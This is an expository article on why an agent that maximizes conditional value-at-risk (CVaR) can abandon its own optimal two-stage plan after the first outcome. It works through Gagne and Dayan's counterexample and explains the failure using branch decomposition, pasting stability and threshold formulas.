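# How a two-stage plan that maximizes CVaR is abandoned after the first outcome

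## CVaR and plans made in two stages

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) summarizes an uncertain return as the average of its worst outcomes. A level α between 0 and 1 sets how much of the probability to include. At α = 0.10, CVaR is the average over the worst tenth. Banks use it to measure the risk of their portfolios. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards how to act, use it to train agents that avoid disasters. An agent with a CVaR objective chooses whatever makes this average highest.

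When an agent that maximizes CVaR plans two decisions in advance and learns something between them, it may want to abandon the plan that was best by its own standard, even though it had planned for that possibility. People who discount the future hyperbolically, giving too much weight to whatever is near, break their resolutions in a similar way. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) describes the mishandling of risk as another, less well-known cause of the same kind of inconsistency.

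### Averaging the worst outcomes

Suppose a return Z can take the values z₁ < z₂ < … < zₙ with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. To find its CVaR at level α, start at the lowest value and collect probability, moving upward, until the total is exactly α. The last value needed, zₖ, will often have more probability than there is room for, and then only the part that fits goes in. Multiply each value by the probability collected from it, add up the results, and divide by α:

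CVaR_α(Z) = [p₁z₁ + … + pₖ₋₁zₖ₋₁ + (α − p₁ − … − pₖ₋₁) zₖ] / α

A textbook example from Oliveira (2026), *Tail Risk Optimization with Discrete Distributions*, shows this partial counting. With its losses turned into returns, the example has three outcomes: −50 with probability 0.05, −10 with probability 0.15, and 0 with probability 0.80. At α = 0.10, the outcome −50 fills half of the tail, and 0.05 of the 0.15 probability on −10 fills the other half. The CVaR is therefore (0.05 × (−50) + 0.05 × (−10)) / 0.10 = −30, and the remaining 0.10 of probability on −10 is not counted.

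The same return has a different CVaR at each level:

| Level α | What fills the tail | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or less | only the outcome −50 | −50 |
| 0.10 | all of −50, a third of −10 | −30 |
| 0.20 | all of −50 and −10 | −20 |
| 0.50 | all of −50 and −10, part of 0 | −8 |
| 1 | everything | −4 |

At α = 1 the tail is the whole distribution, so CVaR is the ordinary mean. As α decreases, CVaR falls or stays the same, and it approaches the minimum outcome as α approaches 0. If there are finitely many outcomes, CVaR equals the minimum once α is no larger than the probability of the worst outcome. An agent that maximizes CVaR is therefore indifferent to risk at α = 1 and cautious when α is low.

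Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, warn against skipping the partial counting and averaging every outcome up to and including the one at the boundary. This shortcut is correct for continuous distributions, where no single value has any probability to split. In Oliveira's example, it gives −20 at α = 0.10 because it averages over the worst fifth of the probability instead of the worst tenth. It also jumps from −50 at α = 0.05 to −20 at any level slightly above that, whereas true CVaR rises smoothly from −50 to −20 as α increases.

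Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, add that careless definitions can lose the mathematical properties that made the measure attractive. These details would matter little for a stock portfolio with thousands of scenarios, but a small decision tree has only three or four outcomes, so the boundary outcome can decide which plan has the highest CVaR.

### Signs, levels and names

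Outcomes here are gains, so the agent maximizes CVaR, and α is the probability of the bad tail. Gagne and Dayan use the same convention, as do Godbout and Durand (2025) in their reinforcement learning paper, *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. Much of the finance literature instead works with losses, which an investor wants to keep small, and states the level as a confidence level, meaning the probability outside the tail. For the example above, Oliveira gives a CVaR of 30 at level 0.90, which is equivalent to −30 at α = 0.10.

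Mixing up the levels is the more dangerous mistake. A reader who copies "α = 0.95" unchanged from a finance paper ends up with an agent that is nearly indifferent to risk, when the author meant one that considers only the worst 5% of outcomes. The sign and level conventions also vary independently. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) describes the portfolio by its profit or loss and uses α for the size of the tail, then flips the sign at the end so that a bad tail gives a positive number. So in any source, a reader needs to check both whether large numbers are good or bad and whether the level is the size of the tail or its complement.

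The names for CVaR vary too. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), who coined "conditional value-at-risk", listed mean excess loss, mean shortfall and tail VaR as existing names for it. Expected shortfall and average value-at-risk are also common.

### Why anyone maximizes it

Value-at-risk, or VaR, is an older alternative to CVaR. It is the return at the boundary of the tail, which is −10 in the example at α = 0.10. If the outcome −50 were −5,000 instead, VaR would still be −10, while CVaR would drop from −30 to −2,505. An investor who watches only VaR can therefore take on the risk of an enormous rare loss without seeing any change in it. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, says expected shortfall makes up for this weakness. For banks that use their own models, its *Internal models approach* requires expected shortfall to be computed at the 97.5th percentile,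 which is α = 0.025 here.

VaR's second defect is that it can rate a combined portfolio as riskier than the sum of its parts, as if diversification were harmful. CVaR never does this, and it also meets the few other basic requirements for a *coherent* risk measure. In *Time Consistency and Risk Averse Dynamic Decision Models*, Rudloff, Street and Valladão (2014) attribute CVaR's popularity to its coherence, its clear economic interpretation and the fact that it can be optimized by linear programming.

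CVaR has a more direct appeal for agents that act in the world. Godbout and Durand give the example of finding a surgical path to an organ, where the route that is shortest on average is a poor choice if it sometimes passes too close to an artery. Gagne and Dayan think CVaR also suits the study of people and of animals, "whose lives often hang on rather thin threads". They fitted a CVaR model to the choices of 792 participants in a two-stage laboratory task. This model did better than one based on plain averages for about 40% of them, and many of those participants had an estimated α below 0.2.

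A drawback of CVaR is that it depends heavily on the tail of the distribution, where the agent usually has the least data. Sarykalin and colleagues note that CVaR can do worse than VaR in practice when the model of the tail is wrong. The problem with two-stage plans is separate, and arises even when the agent knows every probability exactly.

### Plans and the static objective

In a two-stage decision tree, the agent makes a choice, observes a first chance outcome, and makes a second choice, and then chance determines the final outcome. Shapiro's 2009 paper *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming* describes such problems as an alternation of decisions and observations. A *plan*, which Shapiro calls a "policy", consists of a first choice together with a second choice for each possible first outcome. The second choice cannot depend on anything that happens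 after that outcome.

A fixed plan gives each final return a probability, equal to the product of the probabilities along the path that leads to it. The *static CVaR objective* is the CVaR of the total return under that distribution, evaluated once, before anything has happened. The agent computes it for each available plan and adopts the one with the highest value.

Oliveira's three outcomes can be arranged as a two-stage tree with no choices in it. The first outcome is good with probability 0.8, and the return is then 0. It is bad with probability 0.2, and the return is then −50 with probability 0.25 or −10 with probability 0.75. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the original 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80, so the static CVaR at α = 0.10 is −30, as before. The static objective depends only on this overall distribution, not on how the tree splits it into stages.

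Suppose the first outcome was bad. The remaining possible outcomes are −50, with probability 0.25, and −10, with probability 0.75. *Conditional CVaR* is CVaR computed on the distribution that remains after the first outcome. At α = 0.10, the worst tenth of this distribution consists entirely of the outcome −50, so the conditional CVaR is −50. After a good first outcome, it is 0.

(The word "conditional" does two jobs here. In "conditional value-at-risk" it refers to being in the bad tail, and in "conditional CVaR" to knowing the first outcome.)

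The agent's first-stage earnings add the same constant to every return still possible, and adding a constant to a return raises its CVaR by that constant. The agent therefore ranks its remaining options the same way whether or not it counts those earnings.

### Two meanings of time consistency

Under Shapiro's formal condition, simplified to two stages, a plan that is optimal at the start is time consistent if its second-stage part is also optimal for the problem the agent faces after each possible first outcome. Rudloff and colleagues call a policy time consistent if and only if the agent will carry out the decisions it has planned. The two definitions are equivalent for an agent that optimizes again at the second stage and has no ties to break.

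Both definitions leave open what "optimal" means at the second stage. Shapiro and Pichler (2016) emphasize this in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, pointing out that any problem becomes time consistent if the later criterion is suitably tailored. The claim that CVaR is time inconsistent is therefore incomplete without a statement of how the agent will judge its options later.

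The usual way to complete it, and the one at issue here, is the *re-evaluating agent*, which applies CVaR afresh to the remaining returns at the original level α. Gagne and Dayan call this the fixed approach. It is attractive because the agent's attitude to risk, as measured by α, never changes. It also respects Shapiro's proposed principle that the best decision in a given situation should not depend on scenarios the agent already knows cannot happen. An agent can still carry out a policy that violates this principle, and Shapiro offers consistency only as a further consideration when choosing an objective.

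Much of the finance literature uses "time consistency" for a property of how fixed positions are evaluated. The property requires that if position A is worth at least as much as position B after every possible first outcome, then A is worth at least as much as B at the start. Shapiro and Pichler call this dynamic consistency, to distinguish it from the time consistency of plans. Conditional CVaR at a constant level can violate it for every α strictly between 0 and 1.

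The two properties are closely related. If evaluations are consistent and a single plan is best at the start, the agent will not want to leave that plan after any first outcome. If the agent did want to leave it, there would be a better continuation after that outcome. Changing only that part of the plan would give a new plan at least as good as the old one after every first outcome. By consistency, the new plan would also be at least as good at the start, so the old plan would not have been the only best one. This is essentially Shapiro and Pichler's proof.

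That argument depends on the best plan being unique. Shapiro and Pichler give an example with a worst-case criterion, whose evaluations are consistent. Restated in gains, the example has two equally likely branches, and in each the agent picks a number x between 1 and 2. Its return is −x in the first branch and −4x in the second. The best achievable worst case is −4, which requires x = 1 in the second branch and allows any x in the first. A plan with x = 2 in the first branch therefore ties for best at the start, but an agent that reaches that branch will prefer x = 1 and drop the plan. This inconsistency is harmless, since the agent could have picked x = 1 in both branches and kept to it. To exclude such cases, the term *reversal* will be used only when the plan was strictly best at the start and the agent later strictly prefers something else.

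Inconsistent evaluations also don't guarantee a reversal, because the agent may never have to choose between the two positions it ranks in conflicting ways. Rudloff and colleagues studied an investor who divides money between a safe and a risky asset over two to ten periods. When the investor's objective was CVaR alone, with α = 0.05, the investor planned to keep everything in the safe asset throughout and kept to that plan when re-evaluating it.

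## The counterexample step by step

Gagne and Dayan constructed a decision tree in which a reversal happens. Their paper also has a longer tree and a simulated gridworld, but this smaller tree is the main example from here on because it can be worked through by hand.

### The tree and its two plans

Chance first determines which of two branches the agent enters. With probability 0.9 it enters the good branch, where it receives 2 and has nothing to decide. With probability 0.1 it enters the bad branch, where it must choose between a safe option and a gamble. The safe option returns 0 for certain. The gamble returns 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. The agent knows all these numbers in advance, and its CVaR level α is 0.1.

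Gagne and Dayan's own version also has a first action that returns −4 for certain. The worst that can happen otherwise is −2, so no agent that prefers more to less would take this action, and leaving it out changes none of the values below. Without it the agent has no choice at the first stage, and only two plans remain: gamble in the bad branch, or play safe there. The return has this distribution under each plan:

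| Return | Probability if the plan is to gamble | Probability if the plan is to play safe |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Under the plan to gamble, the return −2 supplies 0.01 of the worst tenth and the return 1 supplies the other 0.09, so the static CVaR is 0.7:

CVaR₀.₁ = (0.01 × (−2) + 0.09 × 1) / 0.1 = 0.07 / 0.1 = 0.7

Under the plan to play safe, every outcome in the tail has return 0, so the static CVaR is 0. The agent therefore plans to gamble if it reaches the bad branch. Under both plans, the tail ends exactly between two outcomes, so calculating CVaR doesn't require splitting any outcome's probability.

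### The same agent in the bad branch

Once the re-evaluating agent reaches the bad branch, a return of 2 is no longer possible, and it applies CVaR at level 0.1 to the remaining outcomes. If it gambles, it gets −2 with probability 0.1. This outcome makes up the entire worst tenth, so the conditional CVaR is −2. The safe option returns 0 for certain, so its conditional CVaR is 0. The agent therefore abandons its plan to gamble in this branch and takes the safe option.

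| When the agent judges | Gamble | Safe option | Agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start (static CVaR) | 0.7 | 0 | gamble |
| In the bad branch (conditional CVaR) | −2 | 0 | safe option |

### A thousand runs

If the agent goes through the tree 1,000 times and each outcome occurs in exact proportion to its probability, 900 runs end at 2 and 100 reach the bad branch. If the agent gambles every time it reaches that branch, 10 of those 100 runs end at −2 and 90 end at 1.

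At the start, a level of 0.1 means the worst 100 runs out of 1,000. These are the 100 runs that reach the bad branch, since all the others end at 2. Their returns total 90 − 20 = 70, an average of 0.7. If the agent plays safe instead, the worst 100 runs all end at 0.

In the bad branch, the agent considers only those 100 runs. The worst tenth is 10 runs, all of which end at −2. The runs are the same as before, but the tail has shrunk from 100 runs to 10, so it no longer includes the 90 wins that made the gamble attractive at the start.

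An agent that maximized its average return would gamble at both moments, because the gamble is worth 0.7 on average in the bad branch. Over the 1,000 runs, the re-evaluating agent avoids 10 losses of 2 and gives up 90 gains of 1. Its returns total 1,800, compared with 1,870 for an agent that keeps to the plan.

### Ties, new information and changes of taste

An agent might also drop a plan for more ordinary reasons, and the first to rule out is a tie. Ties arise easily with CVaR because improving an outcome outside the tail doesn't change it. (Shapiro and Pichler say that CVaR is not strictly monotone except when it equals the mean.) For example, if the good branch offered a choice between 2 and 3, an agent that planned to gamble in the bad branch might plan to take 2 and later take 3, because its static CVaR would be 0.7 either way.

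The main example has no such choice. Its two plans are 0.7 apart at the start, and the two options are 2 apart in the bad branch. Raising or lowering each return by up to 0.3 would leave both rankings unchanged, because CVaR cannot change by more than the largest change in any return.

In this example, α, the probability of the bad branch and the gamble's chance of losing are all 0.1. This makes the arithmetic easy, but the reversal doesn't require them to be equal. If the bad branch had probability 0.11, the static CVaR of the plan to gamble would be 0.67 instead of 0.7, still well above 0, and nothing inside the branch would change. If the gamble lost with probability 0.09, its conditional CVaR would be −1.7, still well below 0.

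After the first outcome, the agent learns only that it is in the bad branch. It already knew the gamble's odds, and its plan already included an action for this case. Discovering that the odds were worse than expected would have been another legitimate reason to change the plan.

Other criteria can produce the same pattern. He and Zhou (2021), in *Who Are I*, describe an agent that wants the variance of its final payoff to be as small as possible. A fair coin decides which options it will have:

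- After heads, it chooses between a payoff of 0 or 200 and a payoff of 50 or 150.
- After tails, it chooses between a payoff of 0 or 200 and a payoff of 1,050 or 1,150.

Each option has two equally likely payoffs. Before the toss, the best plan is to take 50 or 150 after heads and 0 or 200 after tails. Both options average 100, so the overall variance is only 6,250, whereas taking 1,050 or 1,150 after tails would raise it to 252,500. But once the coin has landed tails, the option of 1,050 or 1,150 has a variance of 2,500 and the option of 0 or 200 has a variance of 10,000, so the agent switches to the larger payoffs even though it has learned only how the coin fell.

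The variance example is less convincing than the main example as a puzzle about sensible agents. The variance minimizer originally planned to refuse at least 1,050 in favor of at most 200, so the whole episode could be blamed on a criterion that treats good luck as a risk. CVaR never prefers an option that is worse in every outcome. In the bad branch, neither option is better in every outcome, because the gamble can end above or below the safe option.

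A casino gambler in the same survey, taken from work by Nicholas Barberis, is closer to the CVaR agent, because both plan to gamble in an unlikely situation and no longer want to once they reach it. The gambler can make up to ten even bets of $1 and gives too much weight to very small probabilities. At the start, the chance of winning all ten is 1 in 1,024, and because the gambler overweights it, the plan is to place the tenth bet if the first nine win. After nine wins, the chance of winning the tenth is one half, which gets no extra weight, so the gambler may decide to stop.

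That leaves a change of taste, such as the one hyperbolic discounting produces. He and Zhou give an example from the economist Richard Thaler. Some people would rather have two apples in a year and a day than one apple in a year, but when the year is up, they would rather have one apple immediately than two the next day. Delay plays no part in the main example, where every return could arrive on the same day. The agent also uses the same formula and α at both stages.

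Whether this amounts to having the same taste is debatable. He and Zhou cite the economist Mark Machina's observation that many discussions of time inconsistency contain a hidden assumption that the agent will judge the rest of the tree with the preference model it used at the beginning, as though the rest were a fresh problem. Machina calls this assumption *consequentialism*. The re-evaluating agent satisfies it by definition, and the reversal depends on it.

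A later criterion tailored to the plan would remove the reversal. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) shows how to construct one for a given plan, provided that no other plan is uniformly better. The resulting criterion counts only events where the plan does at least as well as the alternative. In the main example, these are the 90 runs in which the gamble wins, where it beats the safe option by 1 to 0. An agent with this criterion would keep to its plan, but only by ignoring the 10 runs in which the gamble loses, which few people would want a cautious agent to do.

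### Every part of the tree is needed

Without the good branch, the agent is certain to face the choice between the gamble and the safe option. The static and conditional CVaR are then equal, at −2 for the gamble and 0 for the safe option, so the agent plans to take the safe option and follows that plan.

The good branch must also return enough for the agent to plan to gamble. Suppose it returned 0 instead of 2. Under the plan to gamble, the worst tenth would then contain the return −2 with probability 0.01 and the return 0 with probability 0.09, so the static CVaR would be −0.2. Playing safe would give 0, so the agent would plan to play safe. If the good branch returns g, where g is between 0 and 1, the static CVaR of the plan to gamble is 0.9g − 0.2, which is above 0 only when g is greater than 2/9. From g = 1 upward it stays at 0.7, so increasing the return of 2 in the main example would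 make no difference to the agent.

The reversal requires a choice in the bad branch. If the agent has to gamble there, its CVaR still falls from 0.7 to −2 when it learns which branch it is in. But that fall is only bad news, and many agents with stable preferences would also be worse off after hearing it.

The gamble's payoff must also be uncertain. If it were a certain 0.5, the agent would choose the gamble over 0 both at the start and in the bad branch, because CVaR at any level ranks certain amounts by size. The agent must learn the first outcome before it chooses. If it had to commit without knowing the branch, it would choose the gamble and could not reconsider.

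### What the reversal costs

Rudloff and colleagues measure the loss from an inconsistent plan by comparing the value the agent expects with the value it achieves, both under the original objective. To find the achieved value, they let the agent optimize again in every situation it can reach, then apply the original objective to the resulting distribution of final results. In the main example, the agent plans to gamble, and this plan has a static CVaR of 0.7. The agent then plays safe instead, so its actual return is 2 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, which gives a static CVaR of 0. The *planning loss* is the difference, 0.7.

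Rudloff and colleagues divide this difference by the planned value, which would make the loss 100% here. A percentage is natural for an investor's final wealth, but the plain difference is the better measure for a tree like this one, because the returns in the main example have no meaningful zero. Adding 10 to every return would leave the agent's choices and the planning loss of 0.7 unchanged, but the percentage would drop to about 6.5%.

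Judged from inside the bad branch, keeping to the plan gives a conditional CVaR of −2, while playing safe gives 0, so the *cost of sticking* is 2. To hold the agent to its plan by fining it for playing safe, an outside party would have to set the fine above 2.

Comparing the 2 with the 0.7 doesn't show that switching is worth it on balance. The planning loss is a difference between averages over the worst 100 runs in 1,000, while the loss from sticking to the plan is a difference between averages over the worst 10 of the 100 runs that reach the bad branch. The agent is evaluating the same switch by its own measure at two different times, and both numbers are specific to α = 0.1.

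The agent would not benefit from knowing at the start that it will later play safe. It has no earlier choice to adjust, and the certain −4 in Gagne and Dayan's version would leave it worse off.

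## The conditioning step that fails

An agent that maximizes its average return never abandons a plan that was strictly best at the start, because the overall average is the sum of each branch's average multiplied by its probability. In the main example, the plan to gamble averages 2 in the good branch and 0.7 in the bad branch, for an overall average of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 1.87. Any change that raises the average in the bad branch raises the overall average by a tenth as much, so the option with the best average after the first outcome is also part of the best plan before it.

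The same method fails for CVaR. At α = 0.1, the conditional CVaR in the good branch is 2. In the bad branch, it is −2 for the gamble and 0 for the safe option. Averaging over the branches gives 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.6 for the plan to gamble and 1.8 for the plan to play safe. The static CVaRs are 0.7 for gambling and 0 for playing safe, so the method gets both values wrong and reverses the ranking of the plans.

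Pflug and Pichler prove in *Multistage Optimization* that static CVaR is never higher than the average of the conditional CVaRs, which is never higher than the mean. The error therefore always has the same sign, but its size depends on the plan. For the plan to gamble, the three values are 0.7, 1.6 and 1.87, so the error is 0.9. The error for playing safe is 1.8, and this difference is large enough to change the ranking.

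No formula can recover the static CVaR from the conditional CVaRs. Suppose we replaced the gamble with a guaranteed return of −2. The conditional CVaR would still be −2 in the bad branch, and the good branch would be unchanged, but the static CVaR would drop from 0.7 to −2. The static CVaR depends on the gamble's wins, and the conditional CVaR at level 0.1 contains no information about them. CVaR has three standard formulas, and this information is lost in a different way in each.

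### The level inside the branch

The good branch returns 2, which is more than the agent can get in the bad branch. Viewed from the start, the tail of worst outcomes therefore includes outcomes from the bad branch, which has probability 0.1, before any from the good branch. If α is at most 0.1, the whole tail lies inside the bad branch and makes up a fraction α/0.1 of it, so the static CVaR of a plan is the CVaR of its bad branch at level α/0.1. This fraction is the branch's *effective level*, the level at which the static objective evaluates choices there. If α is above 0.1, the tail contains the entire bad branch and part of the good one, and the effective level is 1.

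At α = 0.1 the effective level is 1, and CVaR at level 1 is the mean. When planning, the agent therefore compares the gamble's mean of 0.7 with the safe option's 0. Gagne and Dayan note that the plan in their own example was based on all the outcomes in the bad branch, which amounts to using a level of 1 there instead of 0.1.

At α = 0.05, the effective level is 0.5. The worst half of the gamble consists of the return −2 with probability 0.1 and the return 1 with probability 0.4, so its CVaR is (0.1 × (−2) + 0.4 × 1) / 0.5 = 0.4. Computing the static CVaR from the whole tree gives the same value, (0.01 × (−2) + 0.04 × 1) / 0.05 = 0.4.

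At α = 0.2, half of the tail comes from the good branch. The plan to gamble has a static CVaR of (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 2) / 0.2 = 1.35, and the plan to play safe has a static CVaR of 1. The good branch contributes the same amount to both, so the comparison again depends only on the two means in the bad branch.

When the agent re-evaluates in the bad branch, it uses level α, regardless of the effective level there under the original plan. With α = 0.1, the tail it considers is only 1% of the original distribution, so it makes the choice that an agent with α = 0.01 would have planned from the start.

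A general theorem gives the effective levels in any tree. It comes from Pflug and Pichler (2015), in *Time Consistent Decisions and Temporal Decomposition of Coherent Risk Functionals*, who state it for losses and call the tail 1 − α. In terms of gains, it works as follows. Let the first outcome lead to branch i with probability pᵢ, and give each branch a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1/α, such that the weights average 1 (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … = 1). The static CVaR of a return X is then the lowest total that any such weights can produce:

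CVaR_α(X) = min over w of [ p₁w₁ · CVaR_αw₁(X in branch 1) + p₂w₂ · CVaR_αw₂(X in branch 2) + … ]

The product pᵢwᵢ is the share of the tail that comes from branch i. The effective level in that branch is αwᵢ, which is the fraction of the branch that lies in the tail. The minimum is there because the tail must contain the worst outcomes, and any other way of dividing it among the branches gives a higher total. For the plan to gamble at α = 0.1, four possible divisions are:

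| Weight of the bad branch | Level inside it | Gamble's CVaR at that level | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −2 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The lowest total is 0.7, which is the static CVaR. It occurs when the weight on the bad branch is 10, so the effective level is 0.1 × 10 = 1. At α = 0.05, a weight of 10 again gives the lowest total. The effective level is then 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and the total is 0.1 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.4, as before.

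The row with weight 1 corresponds to the re-evaluating agent. If every branch has weight 1, the level stays at α everywhere, and the total is the average of the conditional CVaRs. Weights of 1 always satisfy the conditions, so the minimum cannot exceed that average, which is how Pflug and Pichler obtain their inequality. They also show that levels taken from the right weights allow a valid comparison of plans. If one plan is at least as good as another in every branch, at the levels that belong to the first plan, then it is at least as good at the start. For this purpose, they write, "the choice Z = 1 is not adequate", where Z is the weight.

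In the main example, re-evaluation makes the agent too cautious in the bad branch. It can also have the opposite effect, because the weights average 1, and if one is above 1 another must be below it. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2007), in *Coherent multiperiod risk adjusted values and Bellman's principle*, give a tree without choices in which this matters. It has six equally likely outcomes:

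- The upper branch has returns of −10, 12 and 14.
- The lower branch has returns of −20, 22 and 22.

At α = 2/3, the conditional CVaR is the average of the two worst returns in a branch, which is 1 in both branches. But the static CVaR is the average of the four worst returns overall, (−20 − 10 + 12 + 14) / 4 = −1. Pflug and Pichler resolve the discrepancy by giving the upper branch a weight of 3/2 and the lower branch a weight of 1/2. The effective level is 1 in the upper branch, where the mean is 16/3, and 1/3 in the lower branch, where the worst third is −20. The total is 3/4 × 16/3 + 1/4 × (−20) = −1. An agent that re-evaluated in the lower branch at level 2/3 would be less cautious there than under its static objective.

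The same rule extends to objectives that mix CVaRs at several levels. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) uses it to compute a new level and a new weight for each CVaR in the mixture.

### Weights on the outcomes

The second way to write CVaR puts weights on individual outcomes instead of branches. Multiply the probability of each outcome by a weight w, subject to two conditions: no weight may exceed 1/α, and the weights must average 1, so that the new probabilities still add up to 1. CVaR is the lowest mean that such a change of probabilities can produce:

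CVaR_α(X) = min E[wX], where 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1

Godbout and Durand call 1/α a "perturbation budget". When α = 1, the probabilities cannot change, and when α = 0.1, any outcome can become up to ten times as likely.

The mean of the plan to gamble is lowest when both outcomes in the bad branch get the maximum weight of 10 and the return of 2 gets a weight of 0. The returns −2, 1 and 2 then have probabilities 0.1, 0.9 and 0, and the mean is 0.7. The probabilities of −2 and 1 are the gamble's own odds. The static objective therefore already gives the bad branch a probability of 1, which uses up the whole budget.

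When the agent reaches the bad branch, every outcome in the branch becomes ten times as likely, and the return of 2 becomes impossible. The re-evaluating agent then applies the formula again with a new budget of 10. This is enough to raise the probability of losing within the branch from 0.1 to 1, so the gamble's value falls to −2. The outcome −2 now has a weight of 10 × 10 = 100 relative to its original probability of 0.01, although the static objective never allows a weight above 10.

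The decomposition theorem follows from the same formula. The outcome weights that give the static CVaR have an average in each branch i, written wᵢ. Dividing the weights in that branch by wᵢ gives new weights that average 1 within the branch and are no larger than 1/(αwᵢ), which is the cap for CVaR at level αwᵢ. A larger wᵢ therefore means a lower cap on the new weights within the branch.

*Pasting* is the operation of taking the branch weights from one set of weights and the relative weights inside each branch from another. A collection of weightings is *stable under pasting* if the result always belongs to the collection as well. Artzner and colleagues define pasting for weights that are positive everywhere. The main example shows that CVaR fails the test even with this restriction. At α = 0.1, the cap permits both weighting A and weighting B:

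| Return | Probability | Weighting A | Weighting B | A for the branches, B inside them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.01 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 9 | 1/9 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1/9 | 1 | 1/9 |

Weighting A makes the bad branch nine times as likely without changing the odds within it. Weighting B makes a loss nine times as likely once the agent gambles, with the branch probabilities unchanged. Pasting the two together multiplies their weights, so the outcome −2 gets a weight of 9 × 9 = 81, above the cap of 10. The pasted weights still average 1, and the mean return under them is −1.33, below the static CVaR of 0.7.

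*What risk measures are time consistent for all filtrations?* (Cohen, 2010) also describes stability geometrically, using an idea from the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider. A stable set of probabilities is a kind of rectangle, in which any permitted probability of reaching a branch can be combined with any permitted odds inside it. For CVaR at α = 0.1, the probability of the bad branch can rise from 0.1 to 1, and so can the gamble's chance of losing, but they can't both rise to 1 together because the outcome −2 can never have an overall probability above 0.1. If the bad branch is certain, the chance of losing must stay at 0.1, and if losing is certain within the branch, the branch's probability can't rise above 0.1. The re-evaluating agent ends up applying both increases in full, which the static objective does not allow.

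Artzner and colleagues prove that stability is exactly the condition for consistent evaluations. Their theorem covers any criterion that takes the lowest mean over a closed and convex set of probabilities, and it obtains later values by conditioning those same probabilities on what has happened. It shows that several properties are equivalent, including these:

- The set is stable under pasting.
- The value at the start can be found by working backward, first valuing the position after each outcome and then applying the criterion to those values.
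- A position at least as good as another after every first outcome is at least as good at the start.

The set of probabilities behind CVaR is not stable, so CVaR with this way of updating lacks the other two properties as well.

This theorem does not quite cover the re-evaluating agent, who chooses new weights in each branch instead of conditioning the old ones. Both methods give the gamble a value of −2 in the bad branch of the main example, but they can differ in other trees. Artzner and colleagues therefore treat conditional CVaR at a constant level separately, using their six-outcome tree. The position in that tree has a value of 1 in both branches but −1 at the start. A regulator who accepted only positions with a value of at least 0 would reject it today, even though it will be acceptable tomorrow in either branch.

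### Choosing the threshold again

The third formula replaces the worst fraction of outcomes with a *threshold* b, the return that separates the tail from the rest. Write (b − X)₊ for the shortfall, the amount by which the return X falls below b, or 0 if it does not. Then

CVaR_α(X) = max over b of { b − E[(b − X)₊] / α }

*Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) introduced this formula for losses with continuous distributions. The follow-up, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, covers discrete distributions such as the one in the main example.

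If b rises slightly, the first term grows by the same amount, while the second grows by that amount times the probability of a return below b, divided by α. Raising b therefore increases the expression as long as less than α of the probability lies below b, and decreases it once more than α does. At the best b, the expression equals the average of the worst fraction α of returns.

At α = 0.1, any threshold b from 1 to 2 is optimal for the plan to gamble. With b = 1, only the return −2 is below the threshold. It is 3 below and has probability 0.01, so the plan's value is 1 − 0.03/0.1 = 0.7. For the plan to play safe, any threshold from 0 to 2 is optimal, and b = 1 gives a value of 1 − 0.1/0.1 = 0. The agent can therefore use b = 1 to evaluate both plans.

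Suppose the agent keeps this threshold when it reaches the bad branch. The gamble has a one-in-ten chance of falling short of 1 by 3, so its average shortfall is 0.3. The safe option always falls short by 1. The gamble's average shortfall is smaller, so the agent carries out its plan. The ranking is the same if we use α = 0.1 in the formula inside the branch, which gives the gamble a value of 1 − 0.3/0.1 = −2 and the safe option a value of 1 − 1/0.1 = −9.

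The re-evaluating agent, however, chooses b again for each option. Inside the bad branch, the expression in the formula has these values:

| Threshold b | Gamble | Safe option |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 2/9 | −2 | −2 |
| 1 | −2 | −9 |
| 2 | −11 | −18 |

At the start, the agent was trying to avoid returns below 1, and the safe option was certain to return less than that. In the branch, the agent lowers b from 1 to 0 when it evaluates the safe option. That option's return of 0 then no longer counts as a shortfall, so its value rises from −9 to 0. The gamble's value stays at −2, which is already its maximum, so the agent now prefers the safe option.

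The table also shows why, in the earlier variations on the tree, the agent plans to gamble only if the good branch returns more than 2/9. When the good branch returns an amount between 0 and 1, that amount can serve as the threshold for both plans. The gamble has the smaller average shortfall only when the threshold is above 2/9.

An agent that keeps its threshold after the first outcome will not abandon a strictly best plan in any two-stage tree. Let b be an optimal threshold for that plan. Any other plan, evaluated at b, gets at most its own static CVaR, which is lower than the best plan's. The best plan therefore has a strictly smaller average shortfall below b than every other plan. Average shortfall is an ordinary mean, so it can be calculated branch by branch, like the average return. If another option had an equal or smaller average shortfall in some branch the agent can reach, switching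 to it there would give a plan that did at least as well at b, which is impossible. The planned option therefore has the smallest average shortfall in every such branch.

The conditioning step fails because it swaps the order of an average and a maximum. Static CVaR uses one threshold b for the whole tree, chosen to maximize the average over the branches. Pflug and Pichler show that conditional CVaR follows the same formula, except that the threshold may depend on the first outcome. Averaging the conditional CVaRs therefore means choosing the best b in each branch before averaging. Separate thresholds cannot lower the result, which also explains why the plan to gamble gets 1.6 instead of 0.7.

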